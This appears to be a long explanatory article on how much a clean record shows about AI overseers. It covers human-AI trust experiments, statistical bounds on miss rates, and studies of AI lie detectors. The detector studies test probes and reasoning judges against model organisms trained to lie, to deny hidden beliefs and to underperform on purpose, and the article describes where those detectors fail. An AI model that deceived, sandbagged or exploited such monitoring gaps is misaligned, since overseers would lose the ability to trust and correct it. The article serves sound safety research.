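Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent none. Each additional exchange was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. A replication with a stronger model gave similar results.

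This pattern would arise if participants answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each can answer questions that the other can't. It doesn't require participants to recognize when the model is wrong. On QuALITY, the reading test, participants had no knowledge of their own to use, since they had five minutes and could not finish the story. Conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy on that test.

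The reanalysis does not prove that cross-examination was useless, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues therefore say only that the simpler strategy may explain some of the gains.

Their own first experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023. The participants were unlikely to know the answers already. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Those who also read the arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

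The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants went through four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
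2. They read an answer from GPT-4, another 2023 model, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research.
3. They revised their estimates.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants without the suggestions scored 74%, and those with them scored 73%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

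Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it even when it was wrong. If they had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. After researching a wrong answer, one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

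GPT-4's research suggestions were often poor, as might be expected from a model that had not identified its own mistakes. For the 12 questions it got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

Participants did have some sense of when GPT-4 was wrong, because they moved less toward its wrong answers than toward its right ones. But they all saw the model's answer before starting research, so we can't tell from the experiment how much better they would have done without seeing it first. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using a stronger method such as multi-round debate, might resist the bias better.

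The participants' scores would have been nearly useless for choosing among them. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points in one group and 6 in the other, while chance alone would produce about 6 over 48 independent questions. People who mostly accept the same model's answers get the same questions right and wrong, so even a respectable score of 74% mostly reflects GPT-4's accuracy.

### Why the record weakens as models improve

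An overseer who relies on knowing things the model does not will lose that advantage as the model learns them. Suppose an overseer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answer to the other 60. The table compares two models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 40 questions the overseer knows | 28 | 40 |
| Correct on the other 60 | 42 | 50 |
| Model's total | 70 | 90 |
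| Total after the overseer's corrections | 82 | 90 |
| Model's errors that the overseer corrects | 12 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The overseer corrects 40% of the older model's errors, which raises accuracy by 12 percentage points. The overseer corrects none of the newer model's errors, yet the final answers are more accurate than before. A company that tracked only the accuracy of the final answers would conclude that its oversight had improved.

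Real changes are less abrupt, since a person may know things that even a very good model gets wrong. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found a similar pattern. People and an AI system together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better.

A model's success on ordinary questions may also lead people to trust it on questions they can't check. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human values. The model's long run of correct answers on other subjects could incline the evaluator to believe it before examining any evidence. To find out whether an evaluator can resist this, a company would have to score them separately on cases where the model was wrong,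 which become rarer as models improve.

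## What a record without failures proves

As AI systems improve, an overseer's record may contain no known mistakes. The usual formula for noise then gives zero, which is no help. Engineers who assess nuclear safety software, airliners and self-driving cars often face this problem, because these systems should rarely or never fail during testing. They ask how high the true failure rate could still be, given that no failure has happened yet.

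### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run a 5% chance is found as follows:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 cases would have been less than 5%. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what we believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

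Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators require it when a particular side effect did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

For very rare failures, the rule requires a great deal of evidence. US drivers had about one fatal accident per 92 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive about three times as far, 275 million miles, without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). That is nearly far enough, but the calculation also requires that none of those miles involved a fatality and that the cars and roads stayed much the same throughout.

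Common failures are much easier to measure than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

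### Rare deception

An overseer's record may contain thousands of cases but very few that test its ability to catch deception. If 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive, 10,000 reviewed cases will contain about 10 deceptions. Suppose the overseer caught all 10. The relevant n is 10, which is too small for the 3/n shortcut, so we solve the equation exactly:

upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

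An overseer that misses a quarter of all deceptions could easily have this record. The table shows how many cases stronger claims would need.

| Deceptions, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases reviewed, if 1 in 1,000 is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 29 | 10% | 29,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |

Dividing 3 by all 10,000 cases gives a bound of 0.03% on how often a case is both deceptive and missed, which is different from the miss rate. That bound holds only while deception stays rare. If a new model deceives in 10% of cases and the miss rate is 26%, then 2.6% of all cases would be both deceptive and missed.

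A company can plant deceptions to get more informative cases, but the result then applies only to deceptions like the planted ones. Repeating one test many times does not help much either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero rates of some outcome. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times each, so neither number can go straight into a formula for independent trials. When a report gives 0% without a count, the true figure may be a small number that was rounded down.

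### Misses that nobody discovers

The 26% bound assumes that any miss would have been discovered. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug trial reports none.

Suppose a company knows of 10 deceptions, all of which its overseer caught, but only half of all misses ever come to light. The miss rate could then be as high as 41%. Out of 100 deceptions, an overseer with that miss rate would catch 59 and miss 41, and the company would later discover about 20 of the misses. Those 20 would make up about 26% of the deceptions the company knew about, which is the highest share consistent with a record of 10 catches out of 10. If only a tenth of misses come to light, the miss rate could be as high as 78%. If none do, the record gives no information about the miss rate.

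Deception makes this problem worse than ordinary error does, because a bug that a code reviewer missed may be exposed when the program crashes, but people who have been successfully lied to have little reason to look again.

False alarms can be hard to identify too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car. If the monitor lets the car continue, later events often show whether that was safe. If it brakes, the danger may never develop, and a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the simulation may be wrong. A company faces the same difficulty when an overseer blocks an AI agent's action.

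Salako and Muhammad also find that if logs record failures without separating misses from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the record, but a company usually knows other things about an overseer, such as how its developers built and tested it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when there are few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

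*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a less demanding method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, rather than a full prior. For instance, they might be 80% sure that an overseer misses at most 1% of deceptions. Many different priors fit that statement. The method finds the prior least favourable to the claim and calculates how much confidence the record supports under that prior.

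Suppose the company wants to claim that the miss rate is below 10%. The least favourable prior has only two possibilities. If the overseer is good, it is only just good and misses exactly 1%, which makes a clean record less likely than it would be for a better overseer. If it is bad, it is only just bad and misses barely more than 10%, which makes a clean record as likely as it can be for a bad overseer. After n deceptions without a miss, the confidence is

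confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence (80%), ε is the miss rate it refers to (1%) and b is the bound to be shown (10%). Ten catches raise the confidence from 80% to 91%, and it takes 17 to reach 95%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this formula to self-driving cars. The table gives its results beside the same calculation for the overseer. For cars, the prior belief is that they are 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim is that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

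| Prior confidence | Deceptions caught without a miss | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 476 million |
| None stated (rule of three) | 29 | 275 million |
| 90% | 8 | 69 million |

Strong prior evidence can therefore replace much of the testing, but a company that only hopes its overseer is good needs more testing than the rule of three suggests. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stronger than the prior belief. For example, if the assessor's only prior belief is about a miss rate of 1%, the method will never support a bound of 0.5%.

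A single failure greatly increases the mileage needed to demonstrate safety. To show that cars have fewer than one fatality per 243 million miles, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a fatality at 90% prior confidence. If one fatality occurs, Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.88 billion miles. Under the prior that is then least favourable, a good car is so safe that it would almost never have had the accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is bad.

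Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the least favourable prior also depends on the claim. The prior that gives the least confidence that the miss rate is below 10% is not the one that gives the least confidence that the next 100 deceptions will all be caught, so an assessor who reuses it for the second claim will be too optimistic.

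### How a clean record can lower confidence

In the analysis so far, each further success has increased confidence or left it unchanged. But once the assessor accepts that the successes might have another explanation, a further success can lower confidence.

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its overseer is good, meaning it misses 1% of deceptions, and a 19% chance that it is poor, meaning it misses 10%. In the remaining 1% of cases, the overseer is poor and the company's check for misses is broken, so no miss would ever be recorded. The table shows how the probability that the overseer is good changes as the clean record grows.

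| Deceptions without a recorded miss | Probability that the overseer is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 80% |
| 500 | 34% |

At first the clean record counts against a poor overseer with a working check. But even a good overseer should have missed about three deceptions out of 300, and it has only a 5% chance of missing none. A broken check would produce a clean record every time, so it gradually becomes the likelier explanation. If the company had recorded exactly one miss in 300, the probability that the overseer was good would be over 99.9%, because the miss would show that the check can work. (A check that catches only some misses would still be a concern.)

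In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found this pattern in a more general model, where one failure can make the next more likely. If failures come in long clusters, thousands of successes may show only that no cluster has started yet. The tests may also have been unusually easy, or the procedure that generated them may never produce the inputs that make the software fail.

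Even a slight suspicion that failures cluster can greatly weaken what a clean record proves. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests in a row. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If the assessor initially saw a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to 10%. This is the worst case over all priors that fit the assessor's beliefs. The test results alone cannot rule out a failure rate that high, though this doesn't mean that such a rate is likely.

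The exception is software simple enough that it might contain no faults, such as some nuclear safety systems. Perfect software never fails, so a clean record can never make it less likely that the software is perfect. Salako and Zhao do not expect perfection from the machine learning in self-driving cars, and an LLM overseer is no more likely to be perfect.

A company can test the other explanations for a clean record directly. It could plant misses to see whether its check finds them, and have people re-examine a random sample of the cases the overseer passed. These tests would make a long clean record stronger evidence than another thousand cases of the same kind would.

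### Expanding in stages

A developer would like evidence from hundreds of millions of miles before putting many cars on the road, but can't collect it without doing so. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this circular problem, in which only deployment can resolve the uncertainty that makes deployment hard to justify. Developers usually address it by deploying in stages. They start with so little exposure that weak evidence is enough, and expand as the cars drive more miles without failures.

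Early operation is valuable because most of the risk comes from the chance that the original assessment was wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong assessments. Strigini (2025) gives an example with airliners. If 90% of newly certified models crash once in 10 million flights and the other 10% crash once in 100, the risk of flying on a new model is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. But bad models usually crash early, so after 500 flights without a crash, the chance that a model is bad falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and the risk per flight falls to about 7 in a million.

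In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast to expand a system's use by calculating a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the chance of no mishap stays above a chosen level. They start with a probability that the system will never fail. In case it can fail, they assume the least favourable failure rate, which is low enough to have caused no mishap so far but high enough to make one likely soon.

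With a starting probability of 82%, a record without failures gives 95% confidence that the same amount of future operation will also be free of failures. With a starting probability of 92%, that confidence extends to five times the amount, so a fleet of constant size that has run for two months without failure could run for another ten at the same confidence.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. When a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. If the allowance is five times the distance already driven, the fleet uses it up when the total reaches six times its present value. A fleet that has operated for one year reaches that total √6 ≈ 2.45 years after it started, so its horizon is about 1.45 years, not five. In another example, production quadruples in the fifth year, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 before recovering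 about three years later.

For an AI overseer, exposure is the number of decisions that depend on it and the harm a mistake could do. If the company in the first example began sending its overseer ten times as many cases after two months, the ten-month allowance would last one month.

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap cancels the confidence it gives. It also requires a substantial chance that the system will never fail. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible for simple vehicles in places like factories and mines. For cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for short early periods, when a system with a very low failure rate would be unlikely to have had a mishap yet. An LLM overseer seems more like the cars. Starting small offers little protection against an overseer that behaves well only while the stakes are low.

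### How much old evidence is worth in a new setting

Each stage of expansion may also bring new conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its service to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026. A good average may not hold in every city, and *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Assessors often count either all of the old evidence or none of it.

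Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for something in between. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city through autumn and winter, and the developer wants to make a claim about spring and summer. The unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events in traffic. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

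- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that the same is true in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that the failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

The reason for the third belief is that 14% of winter scenarios are hazardous, compared with only 9% of summer ones. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. As before, the method then searches all priors that fit these beliefs for the least favourable one.

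Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for as much as about 120 in summer. This estimate is rough. They also report that 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence from 84.4% to 89.9% when the car has completed 200 summer ones, and by the formula for a single setting, the same increase would take about 550 more summer scenarios. On either figure, old evidence counts for less than new evidence. Each additional winter scenario also adds less, because no number of them can remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

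Zhao and colleagues' earlier study shows how much that doubt matters. A car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there. How far it must drive in City B to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that City B is no more dangerous than City A.

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B |
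|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed in City A because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the car's safety there, but only an indirect reason to expect the same in City B. A very long clean record in City A can eventually weaken the case for the car's safety in City B. Such a record is very unlikely for a car with even a small failure rate, and the least favourable explanation is that City A is exceptionally easy.

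All these exchanges depend on believing that the new setting is probably no worse than the old one. For a car facing a change of season, an assessor can check this against weather and traffic records. But an adversary, unlike the weather, seeks out the situations that a system handles worst. Suppose an overseer catches every deception except one kind, which makes up 1% of deceptions in the old setting. It would have a 37% chance of catching 100 random deceptions from that setting without a miss. A model that found the weakness could use that kind every time, which would raise the miss rate from 1% to 100% without any change in the overseer.

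Past frequencies therefore do not justify 90% confidence that a setting with an adversary is no worse than one without. It is natural to expect it to be worse. In Zhao and colleagues' model, an assessor who is 90% confident about the old setting, but at most 10% confident that the new one is no worse, can claim nothing about the new setting, however long the clean record.

A record without failures could justify trusting an overseer against a new adversary if the record itself came from facing an adversary. A company might hire testers to get deceptions past its overseer, giving them full knowledge of how it works and many attempts. If the overseer caught everything they tried, the company could reasonably expect it to do no worse against an opponent with less skill, less knowledge and fewer attempts. That reasoning would not cover a model that is better at deception than the testers were.

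## AI lie detectors facing unfamiliar kinds of lying

People do little better than chance at spotting lies when they have only a stranger's words and manner to go on. A company overseeing an AI system can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, measure the activity inside the model, and ask it follow-up questions. Researchers have built lie detectors that use each of these kinds of evidence, and several have good track records. But most of the lies they were tested on came from models instructed to lie. A company would be more worried about a model that had learned to lie during training, and nobody can be sure that the same detectors would catch it.

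*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested how well detectors carry over from one kind of lying to the other. The paper counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. A model that gets a date wrong by mistake is therefore not lying, and neither is one that repeats a falsehood its training led it to believe.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is an LLM judge that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. If the model writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, then denies knowing the user's gender in its answer, the judge can detect the contradiction. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, as the judge. They gave it the whole conversation except the initial instructions, which might have contained an order to lie, and it rated its confidence that the model was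 lying from 0 to 10. They counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. The usual kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is an activation at one layer of the model. Researchers collect these activations from honest and dishonest examples and choose the weights that best separate the two groups.

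Two of the detectors were probes. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe in 2025. It is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and it averages its score over all the tokens of an answer. Cooney and colleagues developed the Did-You-Lie probe. The model is asked whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads its activations as it answers yes or no. A model that lied may well answer no, but considering the question might make the lie easier to detect in its activations.

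The last detector, which Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no access to the model's activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A classifier then uses these 50 numbers to classify the model as having just lied or not.

The probes and the question-based classifier produce scores, and a score above a threshold counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues chose each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of a set of ordinary replies.

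### Prompted lies and trained lies

For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues gave quiz questions to 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under neutral instructions, so a later wrong answer was probably not a mistake. Each model then answered under one of 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and under one of 64 that led it to lie, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the instructions that led to lying also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

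The trained lies came from 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues gave seven hidden behaviours to two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, leaving out one combination that would not lie consistently. Some organisms assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied knowing. One type got mathematics questions wrong on purpose, but only in English. Another invented academic citations when asked about AI safety. Making each organism took four steps:

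1. Write instructions that describe the hidden behaviour and tell the model to deny it when asked.
2. Collect the model's reasoning and answers to about 2,000 questions while it follows those instructions.
3. Have another model make small edits so that the answers fit the intended behaviour better.
4. Delete the instructions and train the model on the edited answers, so that it behaves this way without being told to.

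This kind of training might produce only a reflex, with no belief behind it, so Cooney and colleagues tested the organisms on new tasks where the hidden belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the grammar reveals the speaker's gender. An organism that denied knowing the user's gender used the feminine forms. Across such tasks, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model acted on the assumed gender 78% of the time, and those built on the older one did so 60% of the time. On 94% of new problems, the organisms that underperformed at mathematics reasoned about doing so.

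The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The middle column comes from a follow-up test in which Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. They gave it the same instructions they had used to make the organisms.

| Detector | Prompted lies about quiz answers | Prompted denials about gender | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
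| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning judge | 0.95 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.82 |

The three detectors that do not read reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted quiz lies, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained ones. The Did-You-Lie probe went from weakest of the three on the prompted lies to strongest on the trained lies. A company that had weighted the detectors by their past records would have relied most on the two that proved close to useless on the trained lies.

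Training was not the only cause. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed on denials about gender even when the model had only been prompted to make them. Both methods had learned to recognise a model that gives false facts about the world, and a model that conceals what it knows about the user apparently looks different. Only the Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted denials and then did worse on the trained ones, so training is the likelier explanation for its decline.

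Misplaced thresholds account for some of the loss. AUROC measures a detector's performance without using a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the trained lies, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes both had an AUROC of 0.75. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo probe's threshold discarded nearly all of the information in its scores. Resetting the threshold would help, but that requires known examples of trained lies, which a company would not have for a model that was deceiving it.

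The reasoning judge still scored 0.82, but the test gave it an advantage. To be sure that the organisms were lying, Cooney and colleagues discarded every answer whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A reader of the reasoning therefore had a good chance of catching the lies that remained. The score is little evidence of how well the judge detects lies that leave no trace in the reasoning. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering, the judge scored 0.53.

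All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This encouraging result suggests that a model's knowledge that it is lying becomes easier to find as models improve. Cooney and colleagues caution that they have no such evidence for trained lies, since all 13 organisms were built on two similar models of the same size.

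The difference between a detector's accuracy on prompted lies and its accuracy on trained ones could change a decision. Suppose a model denies having a hidden goal, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that it is lying, and the detector does not flag the denial. If the detector is right 85% of the time on both lies and honest answers, the chance of a lie falls to about 4%. If it is right only 52% of the time, the chance is still about 19%. An evaluator who assumed 85% accuracy when the true figure was 52% would believe the model was probably safe based on almost no evidence.

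Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for these detectors. The first is to support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance it thinks it has a certain goal. They conclude that current methods are far from good enough for this. The second is as one of several tools in an investigation, where even a moderately accurate detector can help investigators decide where to look. The Did-You-Lie probe's score of 0.65 might be enough for this second use.

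### A mistake in an earlier record

The Apollo probe's original record was too favourable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. With the error corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

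The error was in how the code set the threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should have been the average score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. For these data, that threshold was too low, so the probe flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers, and more deceptive answers than it would have with the correct threshold.

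A larger test or shrinkage toward the group average would not have corrected this, because it wasn't caused by chance. Correcting it required someone to rebuild the detector from its description. Cooney and colleagues also found possible errors in the labels of a test set that other researchers had used. The set contained questions about dangerous biology and other hazardous subjects, and treated wrong answers as lies told to prevent harm. A model that checked the answer key disagreed with it for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The checking model may have made mistakes, but if it was mostly right, a perfect lie detector would have scored badly on that test.

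### Cues that accompany truth

A detector can also have a correct record because it picks up on something other than dishonesty. Researchers who train a probe on honest and dishonest answers hope that it will learn to recognise dishonesty, but the two groups of answers usually differ in other ways too. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for these other differences by asking models to play characters who reject basic facts.

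Von Klinski and colleagues wrote 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered factual questions both as themselves and in character, producing 8,916 responses. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. This definition includes a flat-earther's denial that the Earth is round, even though the character is not exactly lying.

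Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, most of which could separate true answers from false ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and every true one followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could have done well just by detecting the instruction. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona instruction, so that the probes had to detect whether the answer was true. Several probes did worse than chance, meaning that they tended to score the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones.

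Three further tests each set truth against a cue that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Honest answers are usually the ones a model is most likely to give. The test included examples in which wrong answers earned points, so that a wrong answer became the likelier one.
- **The character's belief.** The model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without any instruction to express it.
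- **Compliance.** The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave built the DolusChat probe, and von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe in the last row.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same persona instruction | Compliance test |
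|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the answers backwards, and the exception gave reversed results elsewhere. Developers train models to be honest, so a model that says something false is usually also breaking a rule. Von Klinski and colleagues think the probes had learned to detect the rule-breaking. This could partly explain why probes miss trained lies, since an organism that denies its hidden behaviour is doing what it was trained to do. However, the persona experiments did not include any such organisms, so the connection is a guess.

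Compliance cannot fully explain even the persona results. The DolusChat probe had by far the largest training set, with about 130,000 responses, and did worst on the compliance test. Yet its performance hardly dropped when both answers followed the same persona instruction, although the true answer was again the disobedient one. The Did-You-Lie probe showed the opposite pattern on Google's Gemma 4, passing all three cue tests almost perfectly but scoring only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that there are probably other misleading cues that nobody has identified.

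### Two detectors with better results

The new probe is the best evidence that probes can improve. Its training set consists of simple statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements. A third of the examples add an instruction to give the wrong answer. These examples come in pairs, one with the wrong answer and one with the right answer. The right answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction, so a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience to detect truth would misclassify these examples.

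The perfect scores on the three cue tests are not surprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training set with those cues in mind. The results on the personas are more impressive, because the training set contained no characters. The probe's AUROC on the personas was at least 0.900 across three models, with or without a shared instruction. But the personas still come from prompts, and the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes also looked good until somebody tried them on a new kind of lie. A fair comparison would test the new probe on Cooney and colleagues' organisms.

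Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, scores well across a much wider range of problems. It returns a probability for each question asked about a piece of text, without an explanation. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Its median AUROC was 0.886 when it was asked one general question about whether the text showed a given kind of misbehaviour. Without any training on these benchmarks, Jev beat simple classifiers trained on them in 25 of the 31 cases where the comparison was possible.

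That median is weaker evidence about detecting lies than it seems. Only four of the benchmarks concerned deception, and all 540 of their test cases came from Gemma 2 2B, a very small model by current standards. An LLM judge decided which answers were deceptive, and nobody checked its labels against human judgments. Across all ten kinds of misbehaviour, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.949 on benchmarks with unchecked labels and 0.872 on those with checked labels. The two sets of benchmarks differ in other ways, but some of the gap may arise because Jev makes the same mistakes as the LLM judges that supplied the labels.

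Jev is also given only the text, while a lie depends on what the model that wrote it believed. On one deception benchmark, giving Jev the other model's assigned goal raised the AUROC by 0.050, but a company investigating a secretly dishonest model would not usually have that information. Jev's average predicted probability of misbehaviour also differed from the true frequency by a median of 12.5 percentage points, so a cutoff that works on one benchmark may flag far too much or too little on another.

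### The missing test cases

Three of those four deception benchmarks come from a collection called MASK. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody has a set of cases known to be strategic deception, in which an AI system deliberately creates a false belief to achieve something. Without such cases, nobody can measure how often a detector would catch such deception. They use MASK to illustrate this problem.

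Strategic deception differs from simpler kinds because it depends on what the deceiver thinks the target believes. A stick insect deceives predators through its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice behaves more like the dog than the poker player. Researchers can tell the difference by changing the circumstances, for instance by making the owner obviously sceptical, and seeing whether the behaviour adapts.

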